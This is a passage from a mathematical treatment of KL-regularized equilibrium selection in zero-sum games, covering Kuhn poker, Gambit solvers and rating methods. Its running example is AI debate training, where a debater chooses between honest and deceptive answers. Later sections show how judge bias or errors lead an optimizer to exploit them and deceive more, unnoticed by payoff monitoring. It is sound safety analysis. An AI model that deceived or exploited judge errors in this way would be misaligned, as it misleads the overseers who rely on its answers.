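A_ij + Σ_k μ_k A_kj ≥ v (1 + Σ_k μ_k).

Dividing both sides by 1 + Σ μ_k turns the left-hand side into the payoff in column j of a mixture that puts weight μ_k/(1 + Σ μ_k) on each row k and an extra 1/(1 + Σ μ_k) on row i. This mixture earns at least v in every column, so it is optimal, and it uses row i. *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* calls this half of the result the equalizer theorem and proves it by separating a point from a cone.

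We can apply the test to all actions at once with one more linear program. Let x and y range over the two optimal sets, and maximize a number s subject to

x_i + v − (Ay)_i ≥ s for every row i,

y_j + (x'A)_j − v ≥ s for every column j.

By the theorem, the maximum is positive. At the solution, every row either has positive probability in x or has a payoff below v against y, but not both. The surviving rows are therefore exactly those with x_i > 0, and likewise for the columns.

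### Conditioning the reference

The easiest projection arises when every mixture of the surviving actions is optimal. Let S be the set of surviving actions, ρ(S) the total probability that the reference gives them, and ρ_S the reference conditioned on S, which has probabilities ρ_i/ρ(S). For any x that uses only actions in S,

KL(x‖ρ) = KL(x‖ρ_S) − log ρ(S).

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the minimum is at x = ρ_S. In other words, we delete the actions that don't survive and rescale the rest.

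Suppose a debater can be honest, tell a subtle lie that the judge never catches, or tell a blatant lie that always loses. The payoffs are 0, 0 and −1 whatever the opponent does. If the reference policy assigns these options probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the equilibrium tends to (2/3, 1/3, 0) as the KL penalty vanishes. Honesty and the subtle lie absorb the blatant lie's probability in their original two-to-one ratio, so the subtle lie becomes more frequent than it was under the reference.

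Conditioning is also enough whenever ρ_S is optimal, by the exponential form. So it is natural to compute ρ_S first and check whether it guarantees the game's value, since further work is needed only if it doesn't.

### A projection with a constraint

The three-row game with payoffs (2, −2), (−1, 1) and (0, 0) needs this further work. A strategy x earns 2x_1 − x_2 against column 1 and the negative of that against column 2. Neither payoff may be below the game's value, 0, so x_2 = 2x_1 and the optimal strategies are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p). All three rows survive, but player 1 must play the second row twice as often as the first.

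For a general reference ρ, the divergence of such a strategy is

p log(p/ρ_1) + 2p log(2p/ρ_2) + (1 − 3p) log((1 − 3p)/ρ_3).

When we differentiate with respect to p, the constants 1, 2 and −3 cancel. Setting the derivative to zero leaves

log(p/ρ_1) + 2 log(2p/ρ_2) = 3 log((1 − 3p)/ρ_3).

Taking exponentials and then cube roots gives

p / (1 − 3p) = r, where r = (ρ_1 ρ_2² / 4)^(1/3) / ρ_3,

and therefore p = r/(1 + 3r).

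With a uniform reference, r is the cube root of 1/4, about 0.630, and p is about 0.218, as the exponential form gave earlier. With the reference (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), r is about 0.0350 and p about 0.0317, so the limit is roughly (0.032, 0.063, 0.905). This reference is not optimal, since its payoff against column 2 is only −0.05. The projection makes it optimal mainly by shifting probability from row 1 to row 2, and row 3 hardly changes.

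An action that the reference almost never plays can become much more likely if optimal play requires it. Suppose the reference is (0.001, 0.5, 0.499) and row 2 is only safe to play when row 1 is played half as often. The formula then gives about (0.064, 0.128, 0.807), so row 1's probability rises 64-fold and row 2's falls by about three quarters.

Larger games rarely have a closed formula, but the exponential form of the limit reduces them to a smooth problem with one unknown per column. Choose multipliers λ_j ≥ 0 to minimize

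log Σ_i ρ_i exp(Σ_j λ_j (A_ij − v)),

where i runs over the surviving rows only. At the minimum, the terms of the outer sum are proportional to the projection, and the minimum itself equals −KL(x̂‖ρ). The list of surviving rows has to come first. The projection gives the other rows probability zero, and an exponential weight reaches zero only if some multiplier goes to infinity. A solver that includes those rows will therefore keep increasing the multipliers without ever reaching a minimum.

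### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand, but it still has hidden cards and bluffing. Two players each put in one unit and draw one card from a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. Player 1 either bets one more unit or passes. After a bet, player 2 can call by matching it, or fold and lose the unit already paid. After a pass, player 2 can also pass, which ends the hand, or bet, and then player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 units after a called bet and 1 otherwise.

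In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn found every optimal strategy. Player 1 has three plans for each card, giving 27 pure strategies, and player 2 has 64. Player 2 has only one optimal behavior strategy. With the king, player 2 always bets after a pass and calls a bet. With the jack, player 2 bets after a pass one third of the time and always folds to a bet. With the queen, player 2 always passes after a pass and calls a bet one third of the time.

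Against this opponent, player 1's plans have the following expected payoffs:

| Player 1's card | Bet | Pass, then fold to a bet | Pass, then call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 | −3/2 |
| Queen | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| King | 7/6 | 2/3 | 7/6 |

The value of the game is the average of the best payoffs for each card, (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18. By the test above, only the plans that achieve the best payoff for their card survive. An optimal player 1 never bets with the queen, never calls with the jack and never folds the king. Two plans survive for each card, which leaves 8 of the 27 pure strategies.

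Player 1 can't mix these eight freely. Let a be the probability of betting with the jack, which is a bluff, b the probability of calling with the queen, and c the probability of betting with the king. Player 2 both calls and folds with the queen, so both must cost the same against every optimal strategy of player 1. A call wins 2 from the jack and loses 2 to the king, while a fold loses 1 to either:

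2a − 2c = −(a + c), so c = 3a.

Player 2 also both bets and passes with the jack after player 1 has passed. Player 1 then holds either the queen, which always passes, or the king, which passes with probability 1 − c. Setting the payoffs of betting and passing equal gives

(1 − 3b) − 2(1 − c) = −1 − (1 − c), so b = (1 + c)/3 = a + 1/3.

The optimal strategies therefore form a family with one parameter, the bluffing rate a, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3 and determines the other two rates. At a = 0, player 1 never bluffs and never bets with the king. The same set is more complicated when described over the eight pure strategies, because many different mixtures of them lead to the same behaviour. Kuhn lists 12 corners for player 1, which span five dimensions, and 2 corners for player 2, which span one. The counts satisfy the relation between dimensions, since 8 − 5 = 4 − 1.

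To find the maximum-entropy member, we have to say which entropy we mean. Leal averages the entropy of a player's choice over all information sets, where an information set is a decision as it appears to the player who makes it, and gives each the same weight. Only three of these entropies vary within the family. Writing h(p) for −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), we have to maximize

h(a) + h(a + 1/3) + h(3a).

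The derivative is zero where

log((1 − a)/a) + log((2/3 − a)/(1/3 + a)) + 3 log((1 − 3a)/(3a)) = 0.

The solution is a ≈ 0.201, which agrees with Leal's figure. In this maximum-entropy equilibrium, Player 1 bluffs with the jack about 20% of the time, calls with the queen about 53% of the time, and bets with the king about 60% of the time. Never bluffing is also optimal, but it has lower entropy.

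The projection in the payoff matrix gives the same number. If the reference is uniform over the 27 pure strategies, conditioning makes it uniform over the eight surviving strategies, and the projection is the optimal mixture of these eight with the highest entropy. The payoffs depend only on the rates a, b and c, because player 1 uses the plan for only one card in any deal. For given rates, the entropy of the mixture is highest when player 1 chooses the plans for the three cards independently, and it then equals the sum above.

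*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* weights the divergence at each decision by how often play reaches it, which changes the answer. The uniform reference then projects to a bluffing rate of 0.216. Part of the reason is that player 1 has no later decision to make after betting. With the jack or the king, optimal play at that later decision is always the same action, so it differs as much as possible from a uniform choice and adds to the divergence whenever the decision comes up.

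Kuhn also varies the stakes and finds that the family exists only when the bet equals the initial payment. If the bet is slightly larger, the optimal player 1 never bluffs. If it is slightly smaller, player 1 always bets with the king and bluffs close to one third of the time. A rounding error in the payoffs can likewise replace the whole family with one of its ends, so it is worth doing the early steps in exact fractions. *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* notes that a game with rational payoffs has a rational value and rational optimal strategies, which makes exact arithmetic possible.

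### Following the path numerically

The last step is to solve the regularized game at falling temperatures. The obvious method, repeatedly substituting each player's strategy into the other's softmax equation, tends to fail at low temperatures because a small change in one strategy causes a large change in the response. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, the iteration moves away from the equilibrium at every temperature below 1.

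Path-following avoids this by starting where the answer is known. Let λ = 1/τ. At λ = 0 the payoffs have no influence, and each player plays the reference. The algorithm then raises λ in small steps. At each step it differentiates the equilibrium equations to predict the next solution, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, showed that such paths can be traced efficiently and reliably in finite games. The logit solver in Gambit, a free game-theory package, uses this method. It takes longer steps when Newton's method converges quickly and shorter ones when it converges slowly. In a zero-sum game the path never doubles back, because there is exactly one equilibrium at each λ. In other games it can, so the solver measures its steps along the curve instead of in λ.

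The solver assumes a uniform reference, but we can represent other references by copying rows. A row with n copies receives n times the weight in the softmax equation. For the reference (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), we include the three-row game's rows 1, 1 and 18 times, then add up the probabilities of each row's copies.

For games with several turns, Gambit by default works with the choice at each decision, but it has an option to use whole plans instead. The matrix calculation for Kuhn poker corresponds to the whole-plan option. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, avoids listing them by assigning probabilities to sequences of a player's own moves, whose number grows only linearly. Hou's penalty sums the entropy at each decision, weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier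 moves allow that decision to be reached. In Kuhn poker this again selects a bluffing rate of 0.201, because the only decisions with reduced weights are those where optimal play is fixed, and these contribute no entropy.

### When the check misleads

A solver has to stop at some positive temperature, and its stopping rule may not measure how close it is to the selected equilibrium. Gambit stops when no player could gain more than a set fraction of the game's payoff range by deviating. The default is one part in 100 million, but a looser tolerance can allow a strategy well away from the limit. In Moon's game with a reference of 0.9 on row 1, the regularized equilibrium at temperature 0.01 puts probability 0.707 on row 1. Player 1 could gain about 0.009 by deviating and player 2 even less, so this result would meet a 1% tolerance, although the probability in the limit is 0.75.

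Convergence can also be slow. In the sample run in Gambit's documentation, one player's probability of playing a strategy approaches 1/2, but it is still 0.500016 at a λ of about 736,000 and 0.500011 at about 1,077,000. The distance from 1/2 therefore shrinks only about as fast as the temperature, 1/λ.

As the temperature falls, the probabilities can almost stop changing before they are close to their limit. In the careless-opponent game, the probability of honesty hardly changes between temperatures 1 and 0.5, so someone who stopped there would put the limit at about 0.77 instead of 0.7.

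The two players' total divergence from their references is a better guide. Write D(τ) for KL(x_τ‖ρ) + KL(y_τ‖σ), and D_0 for the same total at the projections x̂ and ŷ. The proof of the selection theorem showed that D(τ) never exceeds D_0. We can sharpen this with the best-response identity from the first section, by which playing x̂ against y_τ costs player 1 exactly τ KL(x̂‖x_τ) compared with playing x_τ. Keeping this term and its counterpart for player 2 in the proof gives

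KL(x̂‖x_τ) + KL(ŷ‖y_τ) ≤ D_0 − D(τ).

The gap between the two totals therefore limits how far the regularized equilibrium can be from the projections. It also exposes a mistake in the projection itself. If x̂ and ŷ are optimal but one of them isn't the closest to its reference, the gap stays above a positive number however low the temperature goes. For the careless-opponent game, with the same references as before, the totals are:

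| Temperature | Probability of honesty | Total divergence D(τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.238 |
| 0.2 | 0.726 | 0.575 |
| 0.1 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Limit | 0.700 | 0.693 |

The probability of honesty looks settled between temperatures 1 and 0.5, but the total is only about a third of its final value. By temperature 0.1, the gap is down to 0.007, and the debater is back within 0.002 of the reference.

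## Choosing the penalty and the reference

A game's payoffs determine each player's set of optimal strategies, and which of them the player approaches depends on the trainer's penalty. Replacing the KL divergence from a reference with another penalty can lead to a different equilibrium in the same game.

### Four penalties on one optimal set

The proof of the selection theorem uses little that is special to the KL divergence. Suppose player 1 pays τφ(x) and player 2 pays τψ(y), where φ and ψ are continuous and strictly convex. The two inequalities in the proof still add up in the same way, so

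φ(x_τ) + ψ(y_τ) ≤ φ(z) + ψ(w)

for all optimal strategies z and w. The odds formula no longer applies, but we can do without it. A player who deviates from the regularized equilibrium gains at most τ times the difference between the largest and smallest penalties, which goes to zero, so the limit is still an equilibrium of the original game. Player 1's limit is the optimal strategy with the smallest φ.

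In the three-row game from the previous sections, player 1's optimal strategies are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), with p between 0 and 1/3. We can compare four penalties on this set:

- Negative entropy ignores the reference and always selects p ≈ 0.218.
- KL(x‖ρ) selects p = r/(1 + 3r), with r as in the previous section.
- The squared distance, Σ (x_i − ρ_i)², selects p = (4ρ_1 + 5ρ_2)/14, or 1/3 if that is smaller.
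- The reversed divergence, KL(ρ‖x) = Σ ρ_i log(ρ_i / x_i), selects p = (ρ_1 + ρ_2)/3.

The reversed divergence is infinite when x gives zero probability to an action that the reference uses. The argument still works in this game because each player has an optimal strategy that uses every action.

| Penalty | p with a uniform reference | p with the reference (0.001, 0.5, 0.499) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | 0.218 | 0.218 |
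| KL(x‖ρ) | 0.218 | 0.064 |
| Squared distance | 0.214 | 0.179 |
| KL(ρ‖x) | 0.222 | 0.167 |

The penalties nearly agree when the reference is uniform, but they differ with the second reference because they grow by different amounts when a player uses a rare action. Suppose player 1 raises row 1's probability from 0.001 to 0.2. Row 1's term in KL(x‖ρ) becomes 0.2 log 200, or about 1.06. Its term in the squared distance is about 0.04, the same as for an increase from 0.5 to 0.699. In KL(ρ‖x), row 1's term hardly changes, because its weight is only 0.001. That penalty grows mostly when player 1 takes probability away from actions that are common in the reference. In this game it leaves row 3 at exactly its reference probability.

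The squared distance can also give zero probability to an action that some optimal strategies use. With the reference (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), it selects p = 1/3, which never plays row 3, whereas KL(x‖ρ) selects a strategy that plays row 3 about 2.4% of the time. The KL limit gives every such action positive probability because the KL penalty's slope is infinite at zero probability, while the squared distance's slope is finite there.

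### The reversed divergence and the opponent's mistakes

KL(ρ‖x) equals −Σ ρ_i log x_i plus a constant, so it is a weighted form of the logarithmic penalty used to solve linear programs with interior-point methods. Weed contrasts the logarithmic penalty with the entropic penalty, which is poorly suited to interior-point methods.

If no optimal strategy uses some action, the reversed divergence is infinite at every equilibrium, so the bound above says nothing. We can find the limit from the players' first-order conditions instead. For player 2, they give

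y_j = τσ_j / ((x'A)_j − β),

where β is a constant that approaches the value of the game. A column that costs player 2 a fixed amount therefore keeps a probability proportional to τ. Under the usual KL penalty, such a column's probability shrinks exponentially in 1/τ.

This makes a difference in the careless-opponent game, where honesty beats deception only against a careless opponent. Let the debater's reference be honest 70% of the time and the opponent's be careless half the time. If h is the probability of honesty, the opponent is careless with probability about 0.5τ/h, which is also honesty's advantage over deception. In the limit, the debater's own first-order condition becomes

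0.5/h + 0.7/h = 0.3/(1 − h),

so h = 0.8. The usual KL penalty gives 0.7. The opponent's reference now matters too: if it is careless 90% of the time, the debater's limit rises to about 0.84.

In general, player 1's limit under this penalty maximizes

Σ ρ_i log x_i + Σ σ_j log((x'A)_j − v)

over the optimal set. The first sum covers the surviving rows, and the second covers the columns that no optimal strategy of player 2 uses. Optimization theory calls this point a weighted analytic centre. It stays away from the edges of the optimal set, including those where an opponent's mistake would stop costing the opponent anything.

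### Duplicated actions

Suppose a debater has one honest wording and k wordings of a lie, and all of them receive the same verdict whatever the opponent replies. An entropy penalty spreads the debater's probability evenly over the k + 1 wordings, so the debater lies with probability k/(k + 1). Adding paraphrases of the lie raises this probability, from 50% with one wording to 90% with nine, even though the paraphrases offer no new way to win.

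Under a KL penalty, splitting an action into several equivalent ones doesn't change the equilibrium if we also split its reference probability. Suppose the reference lies 30% of the time, and we divide that 30% among nine wordings of the lie. All nine have the same payoff u, so wording i has weight ρ_i exp(u/τ) in the softmax equation, where ρ_i is its reference probability. The nine weights add up to 0.3 exp(u/τ), which was the weight of the single lie. The total probability of lying is therefore unchanged at every temperature τ, and so is the opponent's strategy. If we instead give every action equal reference probability, counting each wording as a separate action, the KL penalty is equivalent to the entropy penalty, and the number of wordings can affect the result.

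*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless recommends the maximum-entropy equilibrium for rating AI agents, because of how it handles copies of an agent. The paper treats a table of match results as a symmetric zero-sum game, in which each player picks an agent and receives the log odds that their agent beats the opponent's. An agent's rating is its expected payoff against the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The paper's main theorem is that if we add a copy of an agent, the other agents keep their equilibrium probabilities and the two copies split the original's probability equally.

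Their example has three agents that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each has probability 1/3 at equilibrium, and if we copy the third agent, its two copies get 1/6 each. The proof shows that dividing the copied agent's probability between the copies in any way turns an equilibrium of the original game into one of the enlarged game, and that adding the copies' probabilities together reverses this. If the original game has a single equilibrium, this is enough to show that the copies get equal shares, because the equilibria of the enlarged game then differ only in the division, and an equal division has the highest entropy.

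If the original game has several equilibria, entropy also has to choose among them. Dividing a probability q equally between two copies adds q log 2 to the entropy, which favours equilibria that use the copied agent more. The following game shows the effect:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent C | −1 | −2 | 0 |

B beats C by more than A does, so A and B aren't copies of each other. Every mixture of A and B is optimal, and the maximum-entropy one gives each of them 1/2. After we copy B, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives A and each copy of B 1/3, so B's total rises to 2/3. C's rating falls from −1.5 to about −1.67, so the theorem fails for this game. The proof shows only that copying doesn't change the set of equilibria, apart from how the copies share their probability.

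Later papers repeat the stronger claim. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes the method of Balduzzi and colleagues as unaffected by copies, and Leal mentions this property as a reason to single out the maximum-entropy equilibrium. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) also says that the property is guaranteed in two-player zero-sum games, but it identifies the weakness of ordinary entropy in games with more players. If one of two actions has b copies in total, the uniform strategy gives those copies a combined probability of b/(1 + b), and the path of logit equilibria starts from this skewed point.

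Liu and colleagues' remedy is a measure called affinity entropy. It compares actions by their payoffs against every opposing choice and treats actions with identical payoffs as one group. If the actions form C groups of exact copies, the strategies that maximize affinity entropy give each group a total probability of 1/C, divided in any way within the group. Liu and colleagues use such a strategy as the reference in a KL penalty. If we add k − 1 copies of deception to the careless-opponent game, this method gives honesty and deception a total probability of 1/2 each for every k, whereas ordinary entropy gives deception a total of k/(k + 1).

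One test of the method used a three-player game to rank 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added up to 500 redundant prompts chosen to hurt the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini stayed first with affinity entropy, but the rankings changed with ordinary entropy. Under Elo, the chess rating system, Gemini's rank dropped sharply with only 250 extra prompts.

Affinity entropy doesn't help with a lie that gets the same verdict as the truth against every reply. The honest and deceptive wordings then have identical payoffs and form a single group, and affinity entropy is the same however the debater divides probability within that group. Only a reference that distinguishes honesty from deception can determine the division. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises another objection, which is that if a rating method ignores copies of a task, its users can't give important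 tasks more weight. A reference chosen by hand can include such weights, and splitting an action still has no effect if its reference probability is split too.

### References that rule actions out

A player under a KL penalty never plays an action that the reference gives zero probability. To find the limit as the penalty vanishes, we delete these actions for each player and apply the selection theorem to the smaller game, in which the references have full support. The limit is a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game but may not be one of the original game.

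In the careless-opponent game, the limit may or may not be an equilibrium of the original game, depending on which actions the references exclude. If the debater's reference is never deceptive and the opponent's has full support, the debater is always honest and the opponent is always careful in the limit. This is an equilibrium of the original game because deception would also earn 0. If the debater's reference is instead never honest, the debater always deceives, so the opponent loses nothing by being careless and follows its own reference. If that reference is careless half the time, honesty would earn 1/2, so the limit is not an equilibrium of the original game, although the payoff still equals that game's value, 0. The payoff changes if the debater's reference has full support but the opponent's is never careful. The debater is then always honest in the limit and earns 1. The opponent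 could reduce this to 0 by being careful, so the limit is not an equilibrium of the original game. To check a particular case, we compare each deleted action's payoff against the other player's limit strategy with the value of the smaller game. If no deleted action would do better for its player, the limit also solves the original game.

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a single learner. As the temperature falls to zero, the learner's value approaches the best it can achieve with actions the reference might choose, which may be below the true optimum. In the paper's example, the learner picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 for exactly 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A uniform reference picks 1/2 with probability zero, so the limiting value is 0. This loss can't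 occur when there are finitely many actions and the reference gives each one positive probability.

A tiny reference probability has the same limit as a large one in this respect, but during training it can have nearly the same effect as zero. If the opponent's reference is careful one time in a million, the opponent is always careful in the limit but only about 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. Language models normally give every sequence of words some probability, but sampling methods that discard unlikely words can reduce some of these probabilities to zero.

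### Refinements that reward exploiting mistakes

Trembling-hand perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, is another way to choose among equilibria. It requires each player's strategy to remain a best response when the opponent occasionally makes mistakes. Formally, an equilibrium is perfect if some sequence of full-support strategies approaches it and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to every opposing strategy in the sequence.

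In the careless-opponent game, every full-support opponent is sometimes careless, so honesty earns strictly more than deception. A debater without a penalty responds to any advantage, however small, and the only perfect equilibrium therefore has an honest debater and a careful opponent. The KL limit keeps the reference's 30% deception because a penalized debater responds to the advantage of honesty divided by the temperature, and this ratio goes to zero.

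McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) show in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* that the logit equilibrium approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria as errors disappear, and that it selects a single equilibrium in generic games. The selected equilibrium need not be perfect. In the careless-opponent game with uniform references, the logit limit assigns honesty a probability of only one half.

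More than one equilibrium may be perfect. In Moon's three-column game, player 1 can play row 1 with any probability p from 1/4 to 3/4, and all of these strategies are perfect because none of them is dominated. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) also requires players to make mistakes that lower their payoff more far less often than mistakes that lower it less. Suppose p is above 1/2. Column 1 then gives player 2 a lower payoff than column 2 does, so player 2 chooses it by mistake far less often. Row 2 is then the better response, so player 1 would rarely play row 1, which contradicts p > 1/2. The same argument rules out p below 1/2, which leaves p = 1/2.

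Melvin Dresher proposed a direct way to find such strategies in a matrix game. Among all optimal strategies, player 1 keeps those with the highest guaranteed payoff against the columns that an optimal opponent never uses, then repeats the procedure on what remains. In Moon's game, these columns give player 1 payoffs of p and 1 − p, and the smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2. Eric van Damme proved that in zero-sum games this procedure selects exactly the proper equilibria.

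The table compares these rules. Under their reference strategies, the debater is honest 70% of the time and the opponent is careless half the time. In Moon's game, player 1's reference plays row 1 with probability 0.9, and player 2's is uniform.

| Selection rule | Probability of honesty | Probability of row 1 in Moon's game |
|---|---|---|
| KL(x‖ρ) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Negative entropy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
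| Squared distance | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| KL(ρ‖x) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Proper equilibrium | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Perfect and proper equilibrium favour honesty in this game only because honesty earns more than deception against a careless opponent. If carelessness meant failing to notice lies, deception could earn 1 against such an opponent while honesty earned 0. Both refinements would then select a debater who always deceives, while the debater selected by the KL limit would still deceive 30% of the time.

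### Different temperatures for the two players

The earlier weighted bound implies that keeping the ratio between the players' temperatures fixed leaves both limits unchanged. If player 1's temperature τ_1 becomes vanishingly small compared with player 2's temperature τ_2, the bound determines only player 2's limit, and player 1's limit can change.

In the careless-opponent game, the opponent is careless with probability about exp(−h/τ_2), where h is again the probability of honesty. By the odds formula, the debater's log odds of honesty are about

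log(0.7/0.3) + exp(−h/τ_2)/τ_1.

If τ_1 = τ_2², the ratio of temperatures goes to zero, but the exponential still shrinks faster than τ_1 and the limit remains 0.7. To change the limit, the debater's temperature has to fall exponentially fast. With τ_1 = exp(−k/τ_2), the last term becomes exp((k − h)/τ_2), which grows without bound if h stays below k and vanishes if h stays above it. So h converges to k when k is between 0.7 and 1. For k of 1 or more, the debater is always honest in the limit, as in the perfect equilibrium. When the opponent's temperature is 0.1, k = 1 requires a debater temperature of about 0.000045.

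Moon's game behaves similarly. With player 1's reference at 0.9 and the same relation between temperatures, the limit is 3/4 − k for k up to 1/4. For larger k, the limit is 1/2, the proper equilibrium.

For a single learner making a sequence of decisions, a much milder separation of temperatures can change the limit. Jhaveri and colleagues calculate the values of actions at one temperature and choose actions at a higher one, with the ratio of the lower to the higher going to zero. These values include future KL penalties, which are proportional to the lower temperature. If the temperatures were equal, dividing the penalties by the temperature would leave a finite effect on the odds, and the learner could favour optimal actions that lead to smaller penalties later. Dividing by the higher temperature instead makes this effect vanish in the limit. In each situation, the limiting policy is then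 the reference restricted to the optimal actions, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

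## Choosing how small the temperature must be

A training run ends at some positive temperature, so its players resemble the vanishing-regularization limit only if that temperature is small compared with the payoff differences that matter. How small it must be depends on how strongly the reference favours one action over another.

### A fixed difference in payoff

Suppose a debater chooses between an honest answer and a deceptive one, and the honest answer earns Δ more against the opponent's current play. By the odds formula, the odds of deception are then

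x_d / x_h = (ρ_d / ρ_h) exp(−Δ/τ).

Write L for log(ρ_d / ρ_h), the reference's preference for deception. The two answers are equally likely when τ = Δ/L. Deception falls to a small probability ε when

τ = Δ / (L + log((1 − ε)/ε)).

If the reference deceives 90% of the time, L is log 9, or about 2.20. If honesty wins 2 percentage points more often than deception, and a win scores 1 and a loss 0, then Δ = 0.02. With these values, the debater is equally likely to be honest or deceptive at τ = 0.0091, and deception falls to 1% only at τ = 0.0029. At τ = 0.05, the debater still deceives 86% of the time.

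Long texts can make L much larger. A language model computes a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments), so their log probabilities add. A preference of 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token becomes 20 nats over 400 tokens, a factor of about 485 million. With L = 20 and the same Δ, equality requires τ = 0.001 and 1% deception requires about 0.0008.

A gap of 20 nats between two particular texts is common. But if all honest texts earn the same payoff, their total reference probability is what matters, and it is usually far larger than the probability of any single text. The low threshold applies if the reference almost never produces honest text on the question, or if only one unlikely argument wins.

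### Near ties

When Δ is exactly zero, the exponential factor is 1 and the debater follows the reference at every temperature. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that equal rewards or a weak penalty often make the optimum of single-player training highly concentrated. A model whose outputs vary little may therefore have reached its optimum.

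The next table gives the probability of deception when the two answers are exactly tied and when either one has an advantage of 0.02. The reference's probability of deception is 90% throughout.

| Temperature | Honesty earns 0.02 more | Exact tie | Deception earns 0.02 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| 0.03 | 0.822 | 0.900 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 0.549 | 0.900 | 0.985 |
| 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.900 | 0.9999 |
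| Limit | 0 | 0.900 | 1 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the three cases are hard to tell apart, even though their limits are very different. The limit depends on how Δ and the temperature τ go to zero. If we fix a positive Δ and let τ go to zero, deception disappears. If we let Δ go to zero first, the debater still deceives 90% of the time, however low the temperature then goes. If both shrink together with Δ = kτ, the odds of deception approach 9 exp(−k), which can be any positive number, depending on k.

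The selection theorem has the same sensitivity in a game with an active opponent. In Moon's three-column game, raising the lower 1/4 in column 3 to 0.26 turns an exact tie into a near tie. Let player 1's reference play row 1 with probability 0.6 and let player 2's be uniform. Solving the fixed-point equations gives these probabilities of row 1:

| Temperature | Original game | Lower entry 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
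| 0.05 | 0.541 | 0.521 |
| 0.02 | 0.595 | 0.477 |
| 0.005 | 0.600 | 0.286 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.257 |

The change of 0.01 in one payoff would barely affect a run at temperature 0.05, but it determines the outcome at 0.005. Treating payoff gaps well below τ as ties therefore often predicts a run at temperature τ better than solving the exact game at τ = 0. How far below τ the gaps must be depends on L, because a gap of Δ changes the log odds by Δ/τ, which matters if it is comparable with L.

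### Errors in the judge's verdicts

The gap in these formulas is between the payoffs the judge actually awards. If the judge systematically favours deceptive answers by b, the debater responds to a gap of Δ − b. In our example, a bias of 0.02 turns the honest advantage into a tie, and a bias of 0.04 reverses it.

Judging errors that favor neither answer also require a lower temperature. Suppose the judge reverses the correct verdict with probability q, independently of the answer. An answer that should win with probability w then wins with probability q + (1 − 2q)w, so the gap shrinks to (1 − 2q)Δ. With q = 1/4, the gap halves, and so does the temperature needed for any given rate of deception.

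Some errors have a larger effect as the temperature falls. A judge may consistently overrate certain texts and underrate others. Suppose these errors average zero over the reference's deceptive texts, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and don't affect honest texts. The softmax formula gives extra weight to the overrated texts, so the errors multiply the total weight of deception by the average of exp(error/τ), which is exp(s²/(2τ²)). This is equivalent to raising every deceptive text's payoff by s²/(2τ).

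With s = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the increase is 0.02, which cancels honesty's advantage, so the debater deceives 90% of the time instead of 55%. At τ = 0.005, the increase is 0.04 and deception rises to 99.8%; without the errors, it would fall to 14%. At very low temperatures, the normal distribution overstates the increase, because no text is overrated by that much. If the judge's errors have the same spread on honest texts, the two increases cancel. But if the errors vary more on deceptive texts, the optimizer has more to exploit, and it exploits them more fully as the temperature falls.

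These large changes in behaviour may lower the debater's penalized payoff only slightly. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that if x is the optimum for the true payoffs and x' the optimum for the erroneous ones, using x' lowers the true penalized payoff by exactly τ KL(x'‖x). At τ = 0.0029, a judge who sees a tie raises deception from 1% to 90% but lowers this payoff by only about 0.011, so a trainer who monitors only the penalized payoff could easily miss the change.

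### Exponential convergence in linear programs

If payoffs are fixed and no opponent responds to the player, inferior actions disappear exponentially fast. Let S be the set of best actions and Δ the gap between them and the next best. The odds formula implies that the total probability of all other actions is at most

((1 − ρ(S)) / ρ(S)) exp(−Δ/τ).

The best actions also keep the same proportions as in the reference strategy at every temperature, so the distance to the selected strategy shrinks as fast as the payoff error.

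Weed extends the payoff bound to any bounded linear program with an entropy penalty. Three quantities determine it. The gap Δ is the difference in cost between the best corner of the feasible set and the best corner that isn't optimal. R_1 is the largest sum of the entries of any feasible point, and R_H is the largest difference in entropy between two feasible points. If

τ ≤ Δ / (R_1 + R_H),

the penalized solution costs more than the optimum by at most

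Δ exp(−Δ/(R_1 τ) + (R_1 + R_H)/R_1).

For a choice among d actions, R_1 is 1 and R_H is log d, so the threshold is Δ/(1 + log d) and the bound is e·d·Δ·exp(−Δ/τ). With 1,000 actions and a gap Δ of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.0025. At τ = 0.001, the error is at most about one part in nine million.

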